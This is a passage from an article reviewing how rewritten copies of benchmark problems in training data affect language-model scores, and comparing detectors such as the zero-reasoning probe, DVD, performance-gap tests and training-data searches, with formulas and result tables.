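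The second check should remove many of these errors, and there is better evidence for MBPP, where the single closest match was a duplicate for about 90 percent of the problems, compared with only 28.4 percent for Codeforces. Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they searched only 1 percent of the pretraining data and because the judge also missed many real duplicates, including 30 percent of the Codeforces pairs in which the training problem was the more general one.

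### Gains on problems without a copy

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on copies of one half and tested it on the published problems in both halves. They also tested it on another benchmark meant to require similar skills.

The copies differed by benchmark. The MuSR problems in this experiment are long murder mysteries with two suspects. A language model wrote each mystery from a tree of clues. The rewritten copies tell a new story from the same tree, and some also replace the clues about the innocent suspect. ZebraLogic consists of logic grid puzzles, and its copies have paraphrased text, shuffled clues or new categories, such as shapes in place of colours. The MBPP copies have reworded tasks and different Python solutions.

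The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a selection of these runs.

| Benchmark | Copies in training | Exposed half | Held-out half | Other benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Verbatim | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 (TrueDetective) |
| MuSR | Rewritten, innocent suspect's clues replaced | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 (TrueDetective) |
| ZebraLogic | Verbatim | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 (ARC Challenge) |
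| ZebraLogic | Paraphrased | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 (ARC Challenge) |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrased, shuffled and given new categories | −8.9 | −8.5 | +0.3 (ARC Challenge) |
| MBPP | Verbatim | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 (HumanEval) |
| MBPP | Rewritten | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 (HumanEval) |

Training on rewritten copies doesn't always raise scores. On ZebraLogic, the copies had little effect on scores, and the most heavily altered ones lowered them, perhaps because the puzzles and their solutions had become too different from those in the test. ZebraLogic is also a poor test case because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of it word for word, so many of the held-out puzzles weren't new to the model.

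Surprisingly, accuracy on MuSR rose by about 21 points whether or not the model had trained on a copy of the problem, and whether the copies were verbatim or rewritten. If the model had been recalling answers, accuracy should have risen more on the half of the problems whose copies it had trained on.

Olmo 3 more likely learned how to solve such mysteries from the worked solutions, which were written by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. In a shorter run, Olmo 3 reached 86 to 87 percent with Opus 4.5's solutions and 81 to 83 percent with GPT-4.1 mini's. Opus 4.5 itself scored 91.6 percent and GPT-4.1 mini 84.0 percent, so Olmo 3 scored higher when trained on solutions from the higher-scoring model.

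Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the non-duplicate training texts most similar to MuSR problems, and accuracy barely changed. They conclude that the gain comes from duplication and not from similar topics. But even the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4, and none resembled a MuSR problem. A better control would be newly generated mysteries that copy no test problem, with solutions by the same teacher. The copies of the exposed half already serve as that control for the held-out half, and they raised accuracy just as much.

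### A more realistic dose

Training only on copies exaggerates their effect, so Spiesberger and colleagues also ran an experiment at a rate they estimated from Olmo 3's data. They sampled MBPP matches from the most similar 0.1 percent of texts and found that 40 percent were duplicates, which works out to 4 duplicates per 10,000 texts for each test problem. They therefore took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with rewritten copies of 125 MuSR problems, four copies of each. For comparison, they also did one run with verbatim copies and one with no copies.

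The table gives the advantage over the clean run after ten passes, in percentage points.

| Model | Copies | Exposed half | Held-out half | Held-out gain as a share of exposed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Rewritten | 16.9 | 11.4 | 67% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Verbatim | 23.0 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Qwen3 8B | Rewritten | 13.2 | 9.9 | 75% |
| Qwen3 8B | Verbatim | 38.8 | 6.6 | 17% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Rewritten | 15.3 | 11.4 | 75% |
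| Qwen3.5 9B | Verbatim | 37.7 | 11.7 | 31% |

After training on verbatim copies, the two Qwen models got 99 and 100 percent of the exposed problems right, and most of the gain was limited to those problems. With rewritten copies, the gain was smaller, and at least two thirds of it also appeared on problems that had no copy in training. A model that sees four different versions of a mystery has less fixed text to memorize, which may push it towards learning how such mysteries work.

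The duplication rate is somewhat artificial for MuSR, which has no known duplicates in Olmo 3's data. The rate comes from MBPP, whose short tasks programmers write all the time. Copies of all 125 problems together made up 5 percent of the training set. The models also started at 50 to 55 percent on a test where guessing between two suspects gives 50, so they had a lot to learn about the task itself. The Olmo result depends on when training stops. After five passes the held-out half showed no gain, and part of the later gap arose because the clean run fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent.

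### A held-out half that did not improve

Lan and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found nearly the opposite. They trained Qwen2.5-Math on six paraphrases of each problem in half of Omni-MATH, and Qwen3 8B on paraphrases of half of a mixed set of physics, chemistry, business and finance questions. They trained both models first on written solutions, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Accuracy rose significantly on the exposed halves but stayed about the same on the held-out halves, where the models had started at 23.6 and 36.8 percent.

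Lan and colleagues conclude that the gain came from contamination, not better reasoning. That seems right for their models, but it needn't contradict the MuSR result. Every MuSR mystery comes from the same generator and has the same structure, so training on some helps a model solve others. Omni-MATH collects olympiad problems from many areas, and learning to solve a geometry problem helps little with one about number theory. Qwen2.5-Math had also already trained heavily on mathematics, so it had less to learn from a couple of thousand more problems.

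### Is the gain memorisation or learning?

People disagree about what to call a gain from rewritten copies. Yang and colleagues call it overfitting and want developers to remove such copies from training data. Yao and colleagues define contamination as knowledge of the test that doesn't generalise, whatever wording or language the model learned it from. The opposing view is that everyone learns by practising similar problems, and that a model that learned to divide by practising division has not cheated.

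Part of this is an empirical question. Suppose a model trained on the tailor's 96 socks now answers the baker problem correctly. It may have stored the answer 12, learned to solve sharing problems, or become better at arithmetic generally. These possibilities predict different results on other tests:

| Test | Stored answers | Learned this type of problem | Gained a broader skill |
|---|---|---|---|
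| Held-out half of the benchmark | No gain | Gain | Gain |
| Renumbered versions of the exposed problems | No gain | Gain | Gain |
| A different benchmark that needs similar skills | No gain | No gain | Gain |
| An unrelated benchmark | No gain | No gain | Little or no gain |

The held-out halves give a split verdict, with learning on MuSR and stored answers on Omni-MATH.

Results on problems with changed numbers suggest that fine-tuned models recall stored answers, at least when they can't work through the problem. Lan and colleagues had their fine-tuned models answer the published problems and versions with different numbers immediately, without written reasoning. The table gives the percentage correct.

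| Model | Half | Published numbers | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | Exposed | 26.1 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Held-out | 13.8 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Exposed | 24.8 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Held-out | 15.3 | 14.4 |

Changing the numbers lowered the models' scores by about 9 points on problems they had seen paraphrased in training, and by only 1 or 2 points on the rest. In a further run, half of the training variants had new numbers as well as new wording, which should have helped the model learn the method. Qwen3 8B still scored higher with the published numbers (39.2 percent) than with a fresh set (28.6 percent).

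Most benchmark scores, though, come from models that write out their reasoning, and the evidence for that setting is thinner. The earlier finding that new numbers made no difference under full reasoning comes from GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-Math solved about 96 percent of the problems with either the original or new numbers. That leaves almost no room for recall to raise the score, so we can infer little from this finding about harder benchmarks.

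Spiesberger and colleagues found mostly flat scores on other benchmarks. They call the overall pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that training helps with the rest of the benchmark but not with related ones. Their evidence that it doesn't help with related benchmarks is weak, as they partly acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28 percent on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24, so some improvement at detective stories might not show in its score. ARC Challenge consists of science questions, which are a poor match for logic puzzles. The most suitable comparison was between MBPP and HumanEval, since both are sets of short Python tasks that the model can partly solve. Training on rewritten copies of MBPP problems raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points. The alternative solutions in those copies had a comment explaining each line of code, so they may have improved the model's programming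 in general. Scores on unrelated benchmarks, such as a test of everyday physical reasoning, changed by less than 3 points in the MuSR and ZebraLogic runs.

Researchers could agree on all the facts and still disagree about what a benchmark is for. Lan and colleagues accept that if training on altered problems also helps a model solve them with new numbers, the model has learned the problem and its score reflects real ability. Spiesberger and colleagues are stricter, but they consider the objection that developers may now aim to include every common task in the training data, so that it hardly matters in practice whether a model can go beyond that data. They reply that developers should then disclose that their test problems resemble their training problems, and that covering many cases may still not amount to being able to handle new ones.

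The size of the distortion therefore depends on what the reader wants the score to measure. For Qwen3 8B in the realistic-dose experiment, rewritten copies added 13.2 points on the exposed problems and 9.9 on the held-out ones. A reader who wants to know how well the model solves mysteries of this kind would be misled by the difference, about 3 points, while one who takes MuSR as a measure of general reasoning could be misled by all 13. With verbatim copies, the corresponding figures are 32 and 39 points, so rewriting removed most of the distortion for the narrower purpose but left about a third of it for the broader one.

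## Which detectors survive rewriting, and at what cost?

A detector can survive rewriting only if it responds to a problem's answer or meaning instead of its wording. Some methods examine how the model answers, others compare its scores on old and new problems, and others search the training data for text with a similar meaning. All of them require more resources than text matching, and several can test only a whole benchmark, not individual problems.

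### The zero-reasoning probe

In the zero-reasoning probe, which Lan and colleagues introduced in 2026, the tester has the model give its final answer without any working. A model that trained on some version of the baker problem may have learned to go straight from the problem to "12". The tester asks for immediate answers both to the published problems and to versions with different numbers, whose answers the model is unlikely to have stored. If the model does clearly better on the published problems, the tester concludes that it has seen them in some form.

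With an open-weight model, the tester writes the start of the reply, up to where the final answer belongs, and the model has to continue from there. The tester can't do this with a commercial model and can only add an instruction to give just the answer.

To make the renumbered problems, Lan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to change the story and the numbers while keeping the method and the numbers' rough size. Each new answer had to pass a correctness check by two other models. Five students then checked 100 new problems for each of GSM8K and MATH. They found 99 correct in each set, and judged 93 of the GSM8K problems and 94 of the MATH problems to be as difficult as the originals.

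The probe can compare the two sets of problems on any of four measures:

- the share of correct answers
- how often the immediate answer agrees with the one the model gives after reasoning, which requires no answer key
- the probability of the correct answer's first token
- the average probability of all the correct answer's tokens (a geometric mean)

A significance test then gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the model had no advantage on the published problems. Lan and colleagues convert the p-value into a score they call contamination confidence, C:

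B = 1 / (−e · p · ln p) if p is at most 1/e (about 0.37), and B = 1 otherwise

C = B / (B + 1)

For p = 0.01, ln p is −4.605, so the denominator of B is 2.718 × 0.01 × 4.605, or 0.125. B is then about 8 and C is 8/9, or 0.89.

B is an upper limit on the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the result is with contamination than without it. The p-value describes only the case without contamination, but the exact Bayes factor also depends on how large a gap contamination would cause, which nobody knows. The formula gives the largest Bayes factor that a broad class of assumptions about that gap allows, so the true factor may be well below 8.

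The step from B to C also assumes a 50 percent probability of contamination before the test. Under that assumption, C = 0.89 means that the probability after the test is at most 89 percent. If the starting probability were 10 percent, the same result would mean at most 47 percent. C can't fall below 0.5, so it can never count as evidence that a benchmark is clean.

The gap in correct answers is a better guide to the severity of contamination than C, although Lan and colleagues say that C measures severity as well as likelihood. Their figures show that C depends heavily on the number of problems. On one contaminated model, C rose from 0.58 to 0.79 to 1.00 as the number of problems increased from 50 to 100 to 1,000, while the gap stayed at 10 points.

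#### Results on known contamination

The table shows how often immediate answers were correct for the two mathematics models whose developers had trained them on the published problems. The paraphrases keep the original numbers.

| Model | Benchmark | New numbers (%) | Paraphrase (%) | C for the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM8K | 21.7 | 27.3 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-Math | MATH | 20.4 | 30.0 | 1.00 |
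| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM8K | 33.2 | 42.3 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH | 31.3 | 43.1 | 1.00 |

The probe detected the contamination in all four cases, but paraphrasing weakened the signal. On MATH, paraphrasing reduced the gap over the renumbered problems from 16.9 to 9.6 points for DeepSeek-Math and from 18.0 to 11.9 for Qwen2.5-Math. Part of what these models stored was evidently tied to the published wording, though much less than in the completion test, where paraphrasing cut the scores by more than half.

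Lan and colleagues used GSM1K as a clean control. It is a set of new problems written to resemble GSM8K and published after both models' training data ended. DeepSeek-Math answered 16.0 percent of the GSM1K problems correctly and 18.3 percent of the renumbered versions. Qwen2.5-Math scored 23.3 and 22.2 percent. C was 0.50 for both models, and none of the other measures raised it above 0.56.

The models that Lan and colleagues fine-tuned on paraphrases are a more direct test, because their training data contained only rewritten copies. C was close to 1 for the halves of the benchmarks they had trained on and between 0.50 and 0.64 for the held-out halves. C for accuracy was still 0.99 when half of the training variants had new numbers as well as new wording.

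The probe relies on the renumbered problems being as hard as the originals for a model that must answer without writing out intermediate steps. This may not hold even when both versions take the same steps. Dividing 96 by 8 is the same procedure as dividing 91 by 7, but a model may have memorized the first result because it appears in so many texts. Benchmark authors also tend to choose convenient numbers, which could make the published versions easier to answer without written steps. The gap ranged from −2.3 to 1.5 points across the clean controls (GSM1K and the held-out halves), which suggests that any such bias is small.

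#### The audit of commercial models

Lan and colleagues also ran the probe on the public test problems of GSM8K and on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. They tested two Qwen models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, but could use token probabilities only for the Qwen models.

| Model | Benchmark | New numbers (%) | Published (%) | C from accuracy | C from the answer's token probabilities |
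|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM8K | 28.1 | 29.7 | 0.62 | 0.998 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH-500 | 32.4 | 34.0 | 0.52 | above 0.998 |
| Qwen3 | GSM8K | 27.1 | 27.8 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 | MATH-500 | 26.0 | 29.4 | 0.72 | above 0.998 |
| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 53.0 | 55.7 | 0.86 | not available |
| GPT-4o | MATH-500 | 32.9 | 38.0 | 0.98 | not available |
| GPT-5.1 | GSM8K | 53.7 | 54.9 | 0.55 | not available |
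| GPT-5.1 | MATH-500 | 37.6 | 39.6 | 0.55 | not available |

Judged by accuracy alone, Qwen2.5-Math would have looked nearly clean on MATH-500, but its token probabilities were strong evidence of contamination. GPT-5.1's score of 0.55 is based only on text output, so it doesn't show that the model was clean. Lan and colleagues make no claim about the model's training data.

GPT-4o's gap on MATH-500 is fairly large, but its 2.7-point gap on GSM8K is not far above the 1.5-point gap on clean problems. On a large benchmark, even a small bias can be statistically significant.

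Commercial models may also ignore the instruction to answer immediately, though GPT-4o gave a bare answer to 94 percent of the published MATH-500 problems and 93 percent of the versions with changed numbers, and both OpenAI models did so for every GSM8K problem. Lan and colleagues expect the instruction to become less effective as developers train models more heavily to reason step by step. The method works only on problems whose numbers can be changed, so it doesn't yet cover most questions about facts or language.

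### DVD

Liang and colleagues designed the detector DVD (Detection via Variance of generation Distribution) for a model that reproduces a memorized solution in some samples and generates a new one in others. Memorized text should contain few low-probability tokens, and new text should contain more. DVD therefore measures how much the probability of the least likely tokens varies from sample to sample.

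For each sampled solution, the tester takes the m tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, adds up their log-probabilities and divides by the solution's length in tokens, T:

D = (1/T) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ)

The DVD score is the variance of D over N samples:

DVD = (1/N) · Σ (Dᵢ − D̄)²

Here D̄ is the average of D over the samples. Liang and colleagues used m = 20 and N = 50. A high score counts as a sign of contamination.

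Suppose D averages −0.2 when a model recites and −0.6 when it improvises, with a variance of 0.01 in each case. If the model recites with probability π, the overall variance is

0.01 + π(1 − π) · (0.6 − 0.2)².

For a clean problem, π is 0 and the variance is 0.01. If the model recites half the time, the variance is 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.05, five times as high. But if it recites every time, π is 1 and the variance falls back to 0.01. The formula implies that DVD should miss the most thoroughly memorised problems, which CDD is best at finding.

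Liang and colleagues looked for the two states directly by sampling repeatedly from 100 problems. They report that the summed log-probabilities had two peaks for contaminated problems and one for clean problems, which supports the idea. In their case study, however, they say that memorised problems have low and stable difficulty across samples. That would produce a low DVD score, but the method relies on contaminated problems having high scores.

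DVD's AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.77 across the four sizes of Qwen2.5, both benchmarks and both kinds of fine-tuning. The older detectors' AUCs sometimes fell close to 0.5, and DVD had the highest AUC by a clear margin in most settings.

An AUC of 0.75 is still too low for judging individual problems. If the scores of contaminated and clean problems follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5 percent of clean problems catches only about 24 percent of contaminated ones. In a benchmark with 100 contaminated and 900 clean problems, that would mean about 24 correct flags and 45 false ones.

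Solution length can also affect the score. Suppose the log-probabilities of the 20 least likely tokens sum to −30. Then D is −0.30 for a solution of 100 tokens and −0.10 for one of 300 tokens. A model that writes both short and long solutions can therefore get a high DVD score without having memorised anything, and so can a model that knows two quite different methods. Liang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend using the same prompts and length limits throughout, and calibrating the score for each kind of task.

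The AUC also depends on the choice of m. On the 3-billion-parameter model and Omni-MATH, it stayed above 0.74 for values of m between 18 and 26 but fell to about 0.58 at the extremes of the range from 5 to 35. The paper describes the results across this range as at least comparable to those of the older methods, although Min-K%++ reached 0.69 on the same model. Someone testing a different benchmark, where solutions may be much shorter, would have no labelled examples for choosing m.

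The larger doubt is about the experiment, because the contaminated and clean problems probably differed before fine-tuning, and that difference could also have raised DVD's AUC. Liang and colleagues report that DVD worked well from the earliest stages of training, which could be due to rapid learning or to this initial difference. DVD also flagged the problem about five real numbers, whose variant has a different answer, so a flag doesn't always mean that the model has learned the published answer.

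Liang and colleagues left out commercial models because they couldn't contaminate them on purpose, so how well DVD works on naturally contaminated models is unknown.

### Comparing scores on old and new problems

A performance-gap test compares a model's benchmark score with its score on new problems of equal difficulty, without trying to determine what the model stored. GSM1K is the best-known example. According to Braun, its creators commissioned 1,000 problems and matched them to GSM8K on how many people solve them, how many steps they take and how large the answers are. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no gap. Models that gave higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, but the squared rank correlation was 0.36, so familiarity with the text explained only part of the pattern.

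Chance alone can produce a noticeable gap. If a model can solve 70 percent of a certain kind of problem, its scores on two separate sets of 1,000 such problems will differ by at most about 4 points 95 percent of the time. Chance could therefore explain a 3-point gap, but clearly not an 8-point one.

A gap test should in principle work on rewritten copies, because it compares only scores. But it loses power when the benefit of training spreads to new problems. For example, it would probably have missed the rewritten murder mysteries in the realistic-dose experiment, because training on them raised Qwen3 8B's score only about 3 points more on exposed problems than on held-out ones.

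#### Unequal difficulty

If the new problems are harder than the old ones, every model will show a gap. Braun points out that a gap on GSM1K could come from memorised problems, from imperfect matching or from a model that has adapted to GSM8K's style. He suggests training a simple classifier to distinguish the two sets by their text alone. If it succeeds, the sets differ in some way that might also affect the scores.

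ConStat, a 2024 test by Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, uses other models' scores to correct for differences in difficulty between the old and new problems. Suppose models of known quality score 80 percent on the old problems and 76 on the new ones, while the model under test scores 84 and 72. Its score drops 12 points, but 4 of those are probably due to harder problems, since the comparison models also dropped 4, leaving 8 unexplained. ConStat fits the relationship between old and new scores across many models and tests whether the remaining gap is larger than chance would explain. The correction fails if the comparison models are contaminated too, because their own gaps would be mistaken for a difference in difficulty.

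#### Are paraphrases a good comparison set?

Writing new problems is expensive, so a tester may want to paraphrase the published ones. PaCoST, another test from 2024, compares a model's confidence in its answers to the original questions with its confidence on rephrased versions. Higher confidence on the originals can reveal training on the published wording. But if a model trained only on rewritten copies, the published wording is another paraphrase of what it trained on, so there is little reason to expect higher confidence on the originals.

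Even when a model trained on the published wording, paraphrases may not remove its advantage. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* tested 20 ways of updating a benchmark on ten models of 3 to 34 billion parameters. For each type of update, it measured how often a model's result on an updated question (right or wrong) stayed the same after the model trained on the original benchmark. If an update removed the benefit of that training, the results would hardly change.

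After three training passes over MMLU, 85.2 percent of results on the original questions stayed the same. Replacing words with synonyms raised this only to 85.9 percent, and translating the questions into Chinese and back raised it to 86.5 percent. MPA, a heavier combination of edits that also changes the answer options, reached 88.9 percent. None of the 16 updates meant to preserve meaning did significantly better than the original wording on every benchmark.

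Heavy edits also change what the benchmark measures. After MPA, clean models' answers changed between right and wrong on 31 percent of MMLU questions. In one case, the edits turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong. Asking new questions about the same facts largely removed the advantage, and in the best case contamination left 96.5 percent of results unchanged. But clean models' results on the new questions differed from their original results about a third of the time.

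#### Sensitivity to wording

A model may also do worse on a paraphrase because it is sensitive to wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrases of four benchmarks, using settings that removed random variation from the answers. They discarded any paraphrase that shared 80 percent or more of its words with the original or failed two automatic checks of meaning.

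On GSM8K, all 13 models scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on average across the wordings than on the original alone. The models also solved many problems in some other wording after failing the published version, and memory of the published text can't explain those successes. A tester who looked only at the average drop could easily mistake it for contamination.

Suppose a model solves 80 of 1,000 problems only in the original wording and 30 only in the paraphrase. Its score falls by 5 points, although its result changed on 110 problems. If sensitivity to wording is equally likely to help or hurt, it accounts for the 30 gains and about 30 of the 80 losses, which leaves about 50 losses to explain. Memorisation could explain them, but so could paraphrases that are slightly harder to read or that changed the meaning.

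Rewriting may have changed the meaning of some problems. Human annotators agreed that the two versions asked the same thing for 92 to 98 percent of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the benchmark. If the other 2 to 8 percent did differ in meaning, they could account for much of a 5-point drop. Faghih and colleagues report that their conclusions held under a stricter check with several judges.

Taking the most common result over all wordings of a problem removes much of the drop in accuracy. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0 percent on the original GSM8K problems and averaged 89.7 percent over all wordings, but scored 93.6 percent by majority vote. So most of its failures came on particular wordings of problems it could usually solve. A tester with only one paraphrase of each problem could not easily tell these failures from lost recall.

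This also affects the zero-reasoning audit, because its renumbered problems have new wording as well as new numbers. In Faghih and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o lost nearly 5 points on GSM8K when the wording changed but the numbers stayed the same. Wording alone could therefore account for GPT-4o's 2.7-point gap in the audit, although the two experiments prompted the model differently. A better comparison would be between paraphrases that keep the old numbers and paraphrases with new ones. Lan and colleagues tested both kinds on the two mathematics models, and the gaps of 6 to 12 points in those tests are much harder to attribute to wording.

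### Searching the training data by meaning

A tester who has the training data can look for rewritten copies directly. The LLM decontaminator, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, first uses an embedding model to find the k training texts closest in meaning to each test problem. A strong language model such as GPT-4 then decides whether any of them is the same problem. The embedding search limits how many texts the language model has to check, and using a language model for the final decision removes the need for a similarity cut-off that suits every subject.

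Yang and colleagues tested the detector on 100 rewritten pairs and 100 random pairs for each set of problems. Its F1 score was at least 0.94 for English and Chinese rewrites in three MMLU subjects, and at least 0.97 for HumanEval solutions rewritten in Python, C or JavaScript.

Random pairs are easy to reject, though, and a test on only 100 of them can't reveal a small error rate. In FLAN CoT, a collection of worked answers for training, the decontaminator flagged matches for 76 of MMLU's 14,042 questions. If GPT-4 wrongly accepted 0.5 percent of the pairs it checked, those errors could account for nearly all of the matches. The same error rate would matter much less for MathInstruct, a set of mathematics exercises, where the decontaminator found matches for 15.4 percent of the MATH test problems.

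Some searches can also miss copies. Yang and colleagues used k = 1 for CodeAlpaca and FLAN CoT, so GPT-4 checked only the closest text for each test problem. They would have missed a rewritten copy that ranked second.

Even with access to the training text, someone has to decide what counts as the same problem. One MATH test problem asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and a training problem asks how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11, which is plainly the same problem. A less clear case is an MMLU question about which meat goes into a traditional Reuben sandwich. Its match in FLAN CoT describes the sandwich, including the corned beef, and then asks the same question. A model could have learned this fact from a cookbook, so the match is weak evidence of where the answer came from. Broader definitions, such as the one used in the Olmo 3 search,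 give much higher counts of matches.

#### Soft matching

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) screens for text overlap but accepts similar words as matches. Its index of FineWeb-Edu, a 1.4-trillion-token collection of web text, can find phrases with replaced, added or missing words. In 95 percent of test searches, it returned results in under 0.3 seconds.

To look for contamination, they took every run of ten tokens in each test question and searched the training data for it. A run counted as found if the data contained a phrase with a similarity of at least 0.6 to it, and a question counted as contaminated if at least 80 percent of its runs were found.

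For phrases of equal length, the similarity depends mostly on the worst-matching words. If cᵢ is the similarity of the i-th pair of words, the phrase similarity is

1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1)), with β = 10,000.

"Gold" and "bronze" have a word similarity of 0.63, and "medal" and "medals" have 0.85, which gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a phrase similarity of 0.62. If two words in a run have a similarity of 0.63 and the rest are identical, the phrase similarity falls to 0.56, which is below the threshold.

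If each word counts as one token and punctuation is ignored, the baker problem has seven runs of ten words. In the tailor version, six of those runs contain three replaced words and the other contains two. The detector flags the problem only if at least six of the seven runs match. If all the replaced words are equally similar to the originals, that requires a similarity of about 0.71 or more, which is a high threshold for a pair like "baker" and "tailor". The mechanic version would almost certainly escape detection because its sentence structure is different.

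Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks, and soft matching added 36. Yoneda and colleagues checked those 36 by hand and judged 29 to be real matches. Of these, 18 had small differences such as an added comma, and 11 had different numbers. For example, one MATH problem asks for the larger of two numbers with a sum of 25 and a difference of 11. The answer is 18. In the matching problem from the training data, the sum is 139 and the difference is 19, so the answer is 79. A worked solution follows the matching problem, which could teach a model the method but not the answer to the MATH problem.

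The method is good at finding lightly edited copies and renumbered problems. It compares words one at a time, so it can't match even "U.S." with "United States", and the small number of extra matches is weak evidence of how many retold problems the data contains.

### Probing the model's internals

A test could also look for signs of familiarity inside the model. An activation probe is a simple classifier meant to separate benchmark problems from comparable clean ones using activations, the numbers a model computes while reading a text. In principle, a probe could detect familiarity with a problem's meaning, but nobody appears to have shown this for rewritten copies. In August 2026, Braun planned an experiment with paraphrased problems but reported only made-up values to illustrate possible results.

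His tests on verbatim copies were discouraging, as the probe found no contamination in models deliberately given one or two copies of test problems. One result initially looked significant (p = 0.0075), but p rose to 0.0745 once he included the uncertainty in his correction for surface differences between the two sets. An earlier activation probe by other researchers reached AUCs of only 0.54 and 0.52 on the same contaminated models.

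### Access, verdicts and costs

Someone testing a commercial model through its text output can use the zero-reasoning probe or a performance-gap test. Both test sets of problems for contamination, not individual problems. The zero-reasoning probe works with 50 to 100 problems when token probabilities are available. It needs roughly 200 to 500 when the tester knows only whether each answer is right or wrong, and about 1,000 when there is no answer key.

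The probe needs little computation. For a benchmark of 1,000 problems with answers of about ten tokens, the published and renumbered versions together require about 20,000 tokens of output. DVD needs 50 full solutions to each problem, or 25 million tokens if a solution averages 500. A gap test also needs little computation, but new problems can be expensive to write. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* puts the cost of GPQA, a set of 448 questions written by experts, at more than $120,000.

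| Method | Access needed | Level of verdict | Main cost | Evidence on rewritten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-reasoning probe | Output text; token probabilities make it more sensitive | Benchmark | A checked, renumbered version of the benchmark | Detected them in fine-tuned models |
| DVD | Probabilities of the tokens the model writes | Single problem, with many errors | 50 full solutions per problem | AUC of 0.67 to 0.77 in fine-tuned models |
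| Performance-gap test | Output text | Benchmark | New problems of equal difficulty | Depends on how far the training gain spreads |
| LLM decontaminator | Training data | Single problem | Embeddings of the training data, and at least one judgement by a strong model per test problem | F1 of 0.94 or more on prepared pairs |
| SoftMatcha 2 | Training data | Single problem | For 1.4 trillion tokens, a 21.6-terabyte index that took 54 hours to build | Finds light edits and changed numbers |
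| Activation probe | The model's internal activations | Benchmark | A matched clean set twice the size of the suspect set | None |

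## What does a match, or no match, say about a public benchmark?

Most people who check a public benchmark still look for matching text in a model's output or its training data. Sometimes they find matches that chance can't explain. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found hundreds while investigating an odd result with Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models. Other researchers had trained a Qwen2.5 model using reinforcement learning with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500 still rose. The same training did little for Llama 3.1 8B. One possible explanation was that Qwen2.5 had already seen the problems and the extra training only helped it recall them.

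To check this, Wu and colleagues showed each model the first part of every problem and counted how often the model's greedy output matched the rest exactly. One prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the start of a question about how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Qwen2.5-7B completed the question in its published words and then gave the right answer, 7, since n must divide 24 and 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. Llama 3.1 8B completed the same opening as a different question.

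The table gives the percentage of problems each model completed exactly, by how much of the problem it saw. AMC and AIME are American mathematics contests.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 40% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, 80% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, 60% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 39.2 | 17.8 | 3.8 |
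| AMC | 83 | 55.4 | 42.2 | 36.1 | 4.8 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench (May 2025) came out after both models. When shown 60 percent of each problem, neither model completed any of the problems in these two sets, while Qwen2.5-Math completed more than half of MATH-500. This difference is evidence against the explanation that Qwen2.5-Math could complete MATH-500 problems simply because mathematics problems are predictable.

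A model can complete some problems it has never seen if the prompt is long enough. When shown the first 80 percent of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen2.5-Math completed 5 of the 30 and Llama completed 3, although neither had seen them before. Many AIME problems end with a stock request such as "Find m + n", which a model can guess once it has read the rest. A tester who used only long prompts, and had no new contest for comparison, could easily have mistaken these guesses for recall.

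The result for MinervaMath is harder to interpret. The benchmark has been public since 2022, but when Qwen2.5-Math was given the first 60 percent of each problem, it completed only one of the 272, much like its results on the new benchmarks. We would expect about the same result whether the training data contained none of these problems or many of them in other words.

In Lan and colleagues' completion tests, paraphrases got ROUGE-L scores of 0.21 and 0.27, but the tests lacked scores on unseen problems for comparison. Wu and colleagues' results also provide these. They too showed the model 40 percent of each problem, and Qwen2.5-Math scored 0.27 on AIME 2025 and 0.30 on LiveMathBench. The problems differ, but Lan and colleagues kept the best of 16 attempts and Wu and colleagues took only one, which should have favoured the paraphrases. So paraphrasing seems to have lowered the completion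 score to about the level of problems the model had never seen.

### Does recall of a problem raise the score?

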